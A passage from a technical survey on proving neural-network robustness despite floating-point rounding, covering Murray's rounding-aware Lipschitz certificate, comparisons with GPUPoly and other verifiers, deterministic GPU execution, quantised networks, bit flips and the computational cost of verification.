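The final test uses this limit twice. The certifier observes the deployed network's margin at x and has to guarantee a positive one at some other input x′. The Lipschitz constant applies only to the ideal network, so the argument crosses from the deployed network to the ideal one at x, moves to x′, and crosses back:

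1. The ideal margin at x is at least the deployed margin at x, minus E(0).
2. The ideal margin at x′ is at least the ideal margin at x, minus L·ε.
3. The deployed margin at x′ is at least the ideal margin at x′, minus E(ε).

The network is robust on the machine if, for every competing class,

margin − L·ε − E(0) − E(ε) > 0

The small network from earlier shows the sizes involved. Its output was f = 0.3 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), and the property was f ≥ 0. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.3. With L = 4 and a radius of 0.05, L·ε is 0.2, so 0.1 remains to cover rounding. The recurrence gives these values, with the errors as multiples of u:

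| | At the centre | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Input radius r₀ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Deviation D₁ | 4.2u | 4.5u |
| Hidden-layer radius r₁ | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| Error in the output | 18.3u | 19.3u |

The total allowance for rounding is 37.6u, which is about 0.000002 in 32 bits, 0.018 in FP16 and 0.147 in BF16. Only 0.1 is available, so the network passes the test in the first two formats and fails it in BF16. The BF16 network is in fact robust for every input in this ball, but the certificate is too loose to prove it. Every operation except the final addition of 0.3 happens to be exact, so the machine's actual error is at most 0.3u.

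Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Rocq proof doesn't cover everything a certificate depends on. It covers dot products only when the terms are added one after another, although the bound holds on paper for any order of addition. It also doesn't cover the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python that Murray tested and audited but did not prove correct.

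The theory also assumes that the machine keeps subnormal numbers, which TensorFlow replaces with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray shows how to extend the certificate to machines that do this. Replacing a result with zero changes it by less than 2⁻¹²⁶, so only the tiny terms grow, and a certificate computed with the larger terms is valid whether or not the machine keeps subnormal numbers. The Rocq proof doesn't cover this extension.

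### Measuring part of the error

The deviations Dₖ are calculated for the worst case at every layer, and these worst cases multiply. Before deployment there is time to replace some of them with measurements. Murray runs the network a second time at x in the 64-bit format, which can represent every 32-bit weight exactly. At the last hidden layer, the 32-bit run differs from the ideal network by at most the distance between the two runs plus the tiny worst-case deviation of the 64-bit run. This bound replaces the largest part of E(0).

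No one can measure E(ε) this way, because it covers every input in the ball and a run covers only one. The 64-bit run is still useful for reducing the radii. The formula for rₖ multiplies spectral norms, which assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as it can, and real inputs are rarely stretched nearly that much. Murray instead measures the length of each layer's output at x and adds the furthest that a change of size ε could move it. The smaller radii then go into the same recurrence.

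The measurement is used only to establish the ideal network's margin and activations at x. These are the same on every machine, so the certificate isn't tied to the machine used for the measurement. The allowance E(ε) for the deployed machine is still a worst case over all orders of addition.

### What the allowance costs

Murray tested six 32-bit classifiers. Besides MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, they cover EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, in versions with 62 and 47 classes) and HIGGS, a set of particle-physics measurements. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified under each assumption:

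| Network | Radius | Ideal network only | Worst-case rounding | With a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Allowing for worst-case rounding removes about one certificate in 400 on MNIST and well over half on CIFAR-10. The 64-bit run recovers about half of the certificates lost on CIFAR-10.

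The CIFAR-10 network loses more than the 62-class EMNIST network, which loses 1.16 percentage points, because its inputs are longer relative to the certified radius. Network size does not explain the difference, since both have the same hidden layers. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has an average length of 29.2, which is 207 times the certified radius. For EMNIST the ratio is 35. As a result, the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than L·ε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of L·ε on EMNIST. Wider layers also increase the loss, though less. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss grew from 0.42 to 5.93 points. In the 64-bit run, it was at most 1.4 points.

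In the 64-bit format, every input certified for the ideal network is still certified for the deployed one after allowing for rounding. In FP16, the certifier certifies no input on any of the networks. It rejects any layer where n·u is 1 or more, since the bounds are then useless, and CIFAR-10's first layer, with 3,072 inputs, has n·u = 1.5. Murray did not test BF16, but by the same rule the certifier would reject any BF16 layer with 256 or more inputs. These failures reflect the looseness of the bound and do not show that 16-bit networks are fragile. Murray's search for FP16 counterexamples on the natural networks found them only at radii far below the usual ones.

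The certifier also certifies nothing at the usual radii for the three networks whose biases Murray altered to produce false certificates. It is right to withhold the few hundred certificates he could refute, but nobody knows whether it is necessary to withhold the thousands he could not.

Computing time is not an obstacle for networks of this size. On a laptop processor, each input takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds, depending on the network and on whether the certifier uses the 64-bit run. The spectral norms are computed once per network, which takes from 5 seconds to about 3 minutes. The earlier verified certifier needed many hours for CIFAR-10 because it computed the norms in exact fractions. Murray computes the large matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds their rounding error using the same bound on dot products, and adds the result to the norm. This takes under 20 seconds for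 CIFAR-10, and the resulting norms agree with the exact ones to about ten digits.

### How GPUPoly's allowance compares

GPUPoly, part of ETH Zürich's ERAN verification toolkit, uses linear bounds with intervals as coefficients and widens each product to allow for the network's own rounding. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations. GPUPoly also can't use the standard matrix libraries, because they can't round lower and upper limits in different directions.

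Murray ran GPUPoly on his five image networks in two ways. The shipped 32-bit version does its own calculations in 32 bits, so its bounds widen at every step of the backward substitution. He therefore also built a modified version that calculates in 64 bits and charges only for the network's 32-bit products. This version charges too little for the additions, which makes it unsound for a 32-bit network but gives GPUPoly the benefit of the doubt. The figures are verified robust accuracy in per cent:

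| Network | Murray, ideal | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, ideal | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, shipped 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |

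Murray's figures for 32 bits include the 64-bit run. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more precise method verifies more than the Lipschitz bound does on the ideal network, but it loses over nine tenths of that once it allows for rounding. Murray attributes this to where each method adds its allowance for rounding errors. GPUPoly adds one to every product, so the allowances build up with both the depth and the width of the network, while his own method adds one number per layer. GPUPoly was also slower, and its modified version took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor.

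The comparison favours GPUPoly in one way and Murray's certificate in another. GPUPoly works with limits on each pixel, so Murray gave it a smaller input set that fits inside his ball, which makes its task easier. But all the networks were trained with a method that keeps the Lipschitz constant small. An ordinary network usually has a Lipschitz bound so large that Murray's certificate would fail even without an allowance for rounding, whereas GPUPoly might still certify some inputs. The results show that a sound allowance for 32-bit rounding can be practical when the network's designers plan for it, but they are much weaker evidence about networks trained without certification in mind.

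Murray calls ERAN "floating-point-sound", while Szász (2025) states in slides that no existing verifier is. They differ on which executions the proof has to cover, so a deployer who sees the term in a tool's description has to find out which orders of operations and number formats it includes.

### Other verifiers that model rounding

Exact encodings can include rounding too. In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen and Yin (2024) replace the network with an abstract one that contains the effects of its rounding errors, then verify the abstract network with mixed-integer programming. Their tool, FMIPVerify, requires the heavy computation of the exact method. According to Murray, they tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his.

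Several other tools round their limits outwards, but this protects only the verifier's own calculation. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, describes JET, a solver that runs on graphics processors and keeps its intervals valid throughout a complete search. A proof from JET avoids the solver errors in MIPVerify that hid the backdoor, but it is still a proof about the ideal network. Tsao and Talbot also point out that the guarantee can depend on which version of a tool someone runs. For example, the verifier PyRAT rounds outwards on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, because PyTorch doesn't let it control the direction of rounding.

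A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues used tools intended for microcontrollers to convert networks into plain C code. The code specifies the number format and the order of every addition, which the ONNX file leaves open. They checked this code with general-purpose software verifiers, which reason about the rounded result of each operation. If the compiler keeps the order, a proof about the code applies to the device without a separate allowance for rounding.

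Current tools cannot reliably account for rounding on the deployed machine. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 912 problems with known answers. The smallest problems concern a single activation function, for which the researchers could check every possible 32-bit input. Others concern one layer with 2 to 10 inputs, and the largest are whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier gave the right answer to 11% of the problems, a wrong answer to 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one in five of the verdicts reached was wrong, which is too many for a tool meant to establish safety. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them the source code of functions such as the exponential, which the C standard does not define exactly, made little difference.

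The exercise did find cases where rounding removed known violations. Verifiers of ideal networks had found counterexamples for 208 problems, but for two of these, none of those counterexamples worked on the C version. Other violations may still exist in those two cases.

The two verifiers that Szász announced in February 2026, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, would fall between these approaches. Judging by their names, they probably use interval and linear bounds, which would make them usable on networks without a small Lipschitz constant. No paper about them seems to have appeared yet, so their speed and the tightness of their bounds are unknown.

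### Arithmetic outside the bound

Murray's certificate covers any order of adding the products, but it assumes that the activation function introduces no rounding. This is true of ReLU, which either copies a number or returns zero, but not of smooth functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU (common in language models). *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical versions of these functions can be off by several units in the last digit. A certificate could include an extra term for this error if the library's developers guarantee a maximum. Murray expects that residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and batch normalisation (which rescales values between layers) would each need one more term.

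Fused kernels can cause Murray's formula to undercount roundings. The formula counts only one rounding for the bias because it assumes that the machine adds the bias last. A kernel could instead start its running total from the bias, which would then go through as many as n roundings. With biases of a million, as in his altered networks, the formula would greatly understate the possible error. The formula is simple to correct once someone knows when the kernel adds the bias.

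Convolutions raise a similar problem. A convolution is a linear operation, so the theory probably extends to it when the machine computes it as ordinary dot products. Winograd's method instead multiplies sums and differences of inputs by sums and differences of weights, so a bound on sums of the original products doesn't apply. Jia and Rinard's experiment also found the most false certificates with this method.

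Tensor cores do not fit the model. Park and colleagues define an order of addition as a sequence of steps that each add two numbers and round the result, and γₙ comes from counting those steps. A Hopper tensor core instead adds 16 products and a running total in a single step. Numerical analysts have published error bounds for units of this kind, and Murray names them as the way to extend his certificate to 16-bit networks. Such units multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in roughly 32-bit precision, so the bound for a long sum would be far smaller than the FP16 and BF16 figures above. The certificate would still have to allow for the rounding of each layer's output to 16 bits when the machine stores it.

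Even a correct formula fails if the deployer gives it the wrong u, such as the 32-bit value for a network that a recent NVIDIA GPU runs in TF32.

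## Can the deployed computation be fixed to match what was verified?

A deployer can also make the machine compute in one known way that the verifier can follow step by step. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. They do not offer such a verifier.

### Following the machine's order

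Interval bounds are practically sound when the verifier repeats the machine's own operations in the same order and number format.

In one of the backdoored networks that Szász and colleagues built, for example, the added neuron sums 135 terms: four copies of ω/4, a 1, and four copies of −ω/4, repeated 15 times. The exact sum is 15, but a machine that adds from left to right rounds away every 1 and returns 0. Interval bounds computed from left to right contain both values. All ten verifier configurations caught this backdoor, although most of them missed the backdoors whose default order of addition involves no rounding.

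The machine must use the same order of operations on every run, and that order must be available to the verifier. A GPU with a closed-source library often meets the first condition but not the second.

This approach suits interval bounds best, and they are the loosest kind. Linear-bound methods rearrange the calculation, so they can't just copy the machine's order, but knowing that order still reduces the allowance they need for rounding. Suppose a kernel splits a sum of 4,096 products into four segments, sums each with fused multiply-adds and then adds the four subtotals. Each product goes through at most about 1,030 roundings. A bound that covers every order has to allow for 4,096, so knowing the order makes the allowance about four times smaller.

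### What a fixed order costs

Most measurements of the slowdown from fixing the order of additions come from language-model servers, where the batch size changes constantly. Batch-invariant kernels fix this order by dividing the work into the same segments for every batch size, which is slower because no single division is fast for all sizes. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% when SGLang used such kernels, compared with 61.5% in the original demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. It also describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

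Two systems from November 2026 greatly reduce the slowdown from deterministic execution. *Detent* (2026) reports a median response time only 8–11% above that of the ordinary server, while the deterministic modes of the serving programs SGLang and vLLM were 2.4 to 5.7 times slower than Detent. Detent's special kernels account for little of the remaining slowdown, since they add at most 2.8% to the GPU time per token. The rest probably arises because Detent cannot choose a different kernel for each batch.

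The other system keeps the fast kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. This requires what *CoRun* (2026) calls position invariance, which means that as long as the shape stays the same, a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch or on the other requests. Many fast kernels already have this property, so the server only has to pad each batch to a standard size. With batches of four, *BlockLock* (2026) measured a slowdown of 5.4–6.9% for a fixed shape, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the response time.

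Both methods turn the deployed network into a single function, but only for one GPU model and one software version. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse is a set of kernels that give the same bits on different GPUs. The kernels avoid tensor cores and use only standard 32-bit fused multiply-adds, whose results the floating-point standard specifies exactly. They split each sum according to the shape of the matrices alone and add the subtotals in a fixed order, without atomic additions. In seven test multiplications, the outputs were identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100. An earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, which also computes in 32 bits but uses NVIDIA's library, never gave identical outputs on all three GPUs in these tests.

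ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than that earlier method. Without tensor cores, its linear layers also follow the rounding model behind Murray's certificate, which helps a verifier, although its developers did not set out to do this. But ReproFuse does not fix the order of operations inside attention. As a result, on one GPU, the first attention layer differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the difference grew through later layers until it changed one token out of 381,426.

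A fixed order of operations is much less of a burden for a small controller, because a network with a few hundred neurons can process one input at a time in plain C loops, with no batches and no choice of kernels.

### Reproducing GPU arithmetic in software

When the hardware's rules are secret, someone has to work them out before a verifier can follow them. Badash and colleagues used their tests to build Hawkeye, software that reproduces tensor-core multiplication on an ordinary processor. It covers the FP16, BF16 and 8-bit FP8 formats on three GPU generations (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices. It does not cover attention or convolution.

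Cankaya reproduced a complete 36-layer language model, Qwen3-4B. Besides the tensor cores, Cankaya copied the order of addition in each kernel, the points at which the GPU rounds to BF16, and the special units for exponentials and reciprocals. For the exponential, Cankaya stored the hardware's output for every 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. The feed-forward blocks matched exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In an attention block processing 4,000 tokens, none of 71 million intermediate values differed.

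To reproduce a run later, an operator has to record five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format in which they run
- how the work is divided between GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Only the batch size changes while the server is running. No record is enough if a kernel uses atomic additions. The emulator also has gaps. On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's library sometimes selects a proprietary kernel for texts under 250 tokens. Cankaya has also not yet extended the emulator to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the largest language models.

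Both projects aim to let an auditor check individual runs, but a certificate has to cover a whole set of inputs. The tensor cores' rules make that harder because raising an input can lower the output. For example, a tensor core might keep three decimal digits after aligning its terms to the largest one. If the terms are 9.99 and four copies of 0.09, every digit fits, and the total of 10.35 is truncated to 10.3. If the first term rises to 10.0, the last digit kept is worth 0.1, so all four copies of 0.09 are truncated to zero and the result is 10.0.

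Ordinary interval arithmetic relies on this never happening. A verifier that copied the tensor core's steps but computed only with the endpoints of each interval would conclude that the result is at most 10.0, and miss 10.3. It would have to add an allowance for the digits each term can lose. The size of that allowance follows from the rules Badash and colleagues recovered, but neither they nor Cankaya built a verifier that uses it.

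A deployer can also use the emulators to check that the machine still computes as it did when the certificate was issued. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen requests gives a 96% chance of detecting a deviation that affects one request in a thousand. A few dozen processors could do this every day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

Yao and colleagues consider exact replay impractical when many operators use different hardware. Their system accepts any output within an error limit for each operation, and adds 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model. With worst-case limits from floating-point theory, an attacker who altered intermediate values within those limits could change the model's answer in up to 2.4% of attempts. Tighter limits based on measurements stopped every attack the team tried, but measured limits cannot support a proof.

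### Integer arithmetic

If a network computes with integers, the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, because integer addition is exact as long as no intermediate total is too large for its register. A product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products, and few neurons have that many inputs.

The order of operations matters again if the hardware saturates on overflow, meaning that it replaces any result that is too large to store with the largest value it can store. In an 8-bit register with a maximum of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first.

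Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers to represent fractions. With F fractional bits, the integer k stands for k/2ᶠ. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of fractional bits, so each neuron divides its sum by 2ᶠ and rounds down:

output = ReLU(clamp(⌊(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b) / 2ᶠ⌋))

Here the weights w, inputs a and bias b are all integers, and "clamp" limits the result to the range of the format. Because each neuron rounds only once, at a known point, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, citing work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) on bounding its rounding error. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives such bounds for each neuron in fixed-point code generated automatically from a floating-point network.

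A verifier can also represent the rounding exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with a mixed-integer solver, which has no built-in operation for rounding down. If v is the value before rounding, they ask for a whole number z with

v − c ≤ z ≤ v,  where 1 − 2⁻ᶠ ≤ c < 1

If v = 55/4 = 13.75 and c = 0.75, then z must lie between 13 and 13.75, and the only whole number in that range is 13. The constant c works because v is always a multiple of 2⁻ᶠ, so its fractional part is never larger than c. Similar constraints describe the clamp and the ReLU.

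Mistry and colleagues tested the method on 8-bit networks. For an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they settled 100 robustness questions in an average of 162 seconds each, using eight processor threads. An older approach, which describes every number bit by bit, settled none of them within an hour. On ACAS Xu, however, the older approach timed out less often, on 5 of 180 questions compared with 20 for the new one. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) later reported handling networks twice as large as earlier methods could.

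The encoding is exact, but the solver still computes in floating point. Zombori and colleagues used a large weight to fool a program of the same class, so a proof from this solver should be checked independently. The encoding also assumes that values saturate on overflow. Some processors instead wrap around from the largest value to the smallest, and a proof that depends on saturation would not apply to them.

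Many networks that engineers call "integer" are only partly integer. A common scheme stores the weights as integers but adds up the products in floating point, so the result again depends on the order of addition. The language models whose outputs varied at random in Cankaya's tests used this kind of scheme.

### When the network changes after verification

Engineers often verify a floating-point network and then convert it to integers, but the proof may not hold for the converted network. Mistry and colleagues give a small network that computes x₁ − x₂ + 1 for x₁ between 2.09375 and 3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. Its output is never below 2.09375. With four fractional bits, however, the input 2.09375 rounds down to 2.0625, so the output can fall to 2.0625, which violates that bound. Adding bits does not reliably help, since a network can be robust at one precision and vulnerable at a higher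 one.

The direct remedy is to verify the version of the network that will run. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) builds this into training by computing interval bounds for the quantised network and adjusting the weights to tighten them.

An existing proof can still apply to a changed network if someone bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the verified network f and the new network g satisfy f(x) ≥ δ and |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the input set, then g(x) ≥ 0 on that set. The small network used throughout, y = |2x − 1| with x between 0.4 and 0.6, has a maximum of 0.2, so the property y ≤ 0.3 holds with a margin of 0.1. Rounding x down to five fractional bits changes y by less than 2/32 = 0.0625, which is within the margin, so the proof still applies. With four bits, the change could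 be almost 0.125, which exceeds the margin, so this argument fails. The property still holds, however, because the only possible rounded inputs are the four from 6/16 to 9/16, and the largest output among them is 0.25.

Tighter bounds on the difference therefore let more proofs carry over to the deployed network. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute these bounds with zonotopes that handle rounding and clamping together. On ACAS Xu, their bounds were 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, for the two smallest input sets they tried. Verifiers can use the same idea for retrained or pruned networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) belongs to a line of work that analyses two networks together so that what they share cancels out. This works best after a small update. Retraining from scratch produces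 quite different weights, so a new proof is usually simpler. For compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee of similar behaviour, which is weaker than a proof for every input.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, avoid the need for the two networks to agree everywhere. For each class, they compute the largest margin with which the quantised network can choose that class when the original would choose another. In use, the system compares each margin with this limit:

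1. Run the 8-bit network. If its margin is above the limit for the chosen class, return that class.
2. Otherwise repeat the test with 12 bits, and then with 16.
3. If no margin is large enough, run the original network.

The final answer then always matches the original network's, so any proof about which class the original chooses applies to the whole system. On average, the 8-bit networks' own answers were guaranteed to match for 55% of test inputs, and the 16-bit networks' for 99%. The limits are cautious, because the 8-bit networks actually agreed with the originals on at least 96.8% of test inputs. Even with the repeated runs, the multiplications take 3.8 times less computation than in the original network.

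Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters with networks trained on ACAS Xu data. The aircraft's path differed from the original by an average of 72,104 feet (almost 14 miles) with 8-bit networks and 4,669 feet with 16-bit networks. The combined system followed the original path every time.

Computing the method's margins took up to an hour and a half for networks with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons, because the analysis covers every possible input. The method also treats the original network as ideal and ignores rounding in the quantised network's sums. A strict guarantee would require adding a small allowance for rounding to each margin, and a separate allowance for the original network when it runs as the last resort.

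Compilation can invalidate a proof without changing any weights, because a compiler may reorder sums or fuse operations, which can change how results are rounded. A proof that assumes a particular order of operations therefore applies to one compiled program, and a deployer who updates the compiler, library or driver has to confirm that the order is still the same.

### What aviation guidance asks for

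Aviation regulators treat moving a trained model to the target hardware as a step that needs its own evidence. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft. An applicant should identify every conversion or optimisation made after training and show that none has harmed the properties established earlier. The applicant should also assess how differences between the training computer and the target platform could affect the model's behaviour. This leaves room for small numerical differences that the applicant can justify.

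The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for public comment until February 2026. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed engineering standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when the proposal appeared.

### Flipped bits

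Even a perfect model of the arithmetic is accurate only if the hardware works. Radiation or a failing memory cell can flip a stored bit, and an attacker can sometimes cause flips too. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A single flip changes an 8-bit integer weight by at most 128 steps, which limits the damage.

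A verifier can cover a limited number of bit flips by treating them as part of the input set. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem for integer networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so at 8 bits each, about 104,000 single flips are possible. The verifier can reduce these to about 13,000 cases by giving one weight at a time an interval that contains all eight of its altered values. Two simultaneous flips allow about 5.4 billion combinations, which is too many to check separately in practice.

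Such a proof also applies only to faults in the parts of the system it models. A certificate for flipped weights does not cover a fault in the circuit that multiplies them, or one that changes a program instruction. Error-correcting memory can repair single bit flips in stored weights, and running the calculation on two processors and comparing the results can reveal many of the other faults. The safety argument then depends on how often faults occur and how many of them these measures catch, which engineers have to estimate from hardware data.

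## How much computation would a practical guarantee need?

Proving a property of a small controller can take two seconds, while verifying a single image classifier can take over two weeks on a GPU and still leave some questions unanswered. In the worst case, the time for an exact proof doubles with each extra neuron whose mode the verifier can't determine in advance. How close a real problem comes to this worst case depends less on the number of parameters than on how tight the bounds are and how much the proof has to cover.

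### Which problems are hard in theory?

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps some input that meets one set of linear conditions to an output that meets another. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly once they are found, and here a solution is a counterexample. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and all known methods take exponential time on some cases.

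A verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that there is none. A proof by cases, which a small program can check, may therefore be exponentially long.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in the original argument and showed that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem NP-hard. The usual argument disguises a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

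ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output starts at 1 and subtracts one such neuron per clause, so it stays at 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would make no sense in the puzzle. For each variable, the network therefore computes

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere in between. The second output adds these up. An input that keeps the first output at 1 and the second at 0 is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that could always answer quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

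Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of 100 test networks of this type, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the hardest puzzles as they grow. The test puzzles are random, and ordinary logic solvers also solve random puzzles of this size easily.

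Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved a stronger result for quantised networks in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. They showed that verifying a network's exact bit-level behaviour is PSPACE-hard when the property being checked is also stated in terms of bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

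That result probably matters less for a particular device than it seems to. If the format is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample is short and one run of the network checks it, so the problem is back in NP. The extra difficulty must come from letting the width of the numbers grow with the problem. Allowing for rounding under every order of additions also keeps the search for a counterexample in NP, because a counterexample can specify an input and an order, and one run in that order checks it. But it gives a verifier many more possibilities to rule out.

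### Where the time goes

Each undecided ReLU can be active or inactive, so 30 of them produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. At a million cases a second, checking them all takes 18 minutes. With 60 undecided ReLUs, checking every case at that rate takes over 36,000 years. Faster hardware makes little difference, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more ReLUs in the same time.

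Testing every input is feasible only for the smallest problems. A function of one 32-bit number, like the activation functions that Manino and colleagues checked exhaustively, has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second takes about 72 minutes. Testing a function of two 32-bit numbers at the same rate would take more than 580,000 years.

Good bounds save a verifier from checking most cases individually, because one bound can settle many at once. Suppose a verifier has fixed the modes of 5 neurons out of 30, and the bounds then prove the property. That one calculation covers all 2²⁵ combinations of the other neurons, about 34 million cases. If the bounds always succeed once ten neurons are fixed, the verifier has to settle 1,024 cases instead of about a billion. It needs to fix few neurons when the property holds by a wide margin, but may need to fix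 nearly all of them when the property only just holds.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but does no splitting. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the best branch-and-bound tools proved all 139. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of 121, so splitting was hardly necessary. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks leave out problems that simple bounds can solve.

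Recent improvements mostly make each split more productive. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, include a description of BICCOS, a technique in α,β-CROWN that turns solved cases into new constraints. Suppose the verifier proves the property when neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 7 is inactive, then finds that the proof never used the condition on neuron 1. With a variable a for each neuron that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, the constraint

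a₃ ≤ a₇

excludes the same combination of neurons 3 and 7 from the rest of the search, including the half where neuron 1 is inactive.

In 2025 the same team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input set that a case has already ruled out and then tightens the bounds on what remains. In the small example y = |2x − 1|, this step narrowed x from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6 once the first neuron was active. The developers report that it cut the total running time by over half when they verified the stability of neural controllers. In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases to check, so a saving of that size makes room for only about one more.

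### What current verifiers can do

The annual competition is the best available measure of current practice. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, most entrants chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a mid-range GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, which fewer entrants had voted for. Time limits in the regular track averaged 141 seconds per problem.

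α,β-CROWN won both times. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular problems in 2025 (95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94%). The slight fall doesn't mean that the tool got worse, since several hard benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular one. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it went from 129 to 160 solved problems out of 200. On vision transformers it went from 125 to 123. The organisers draw new problems for some benchmarks each year, so small changes mean little.

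Its results on a few of the 2026 benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | under 2 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
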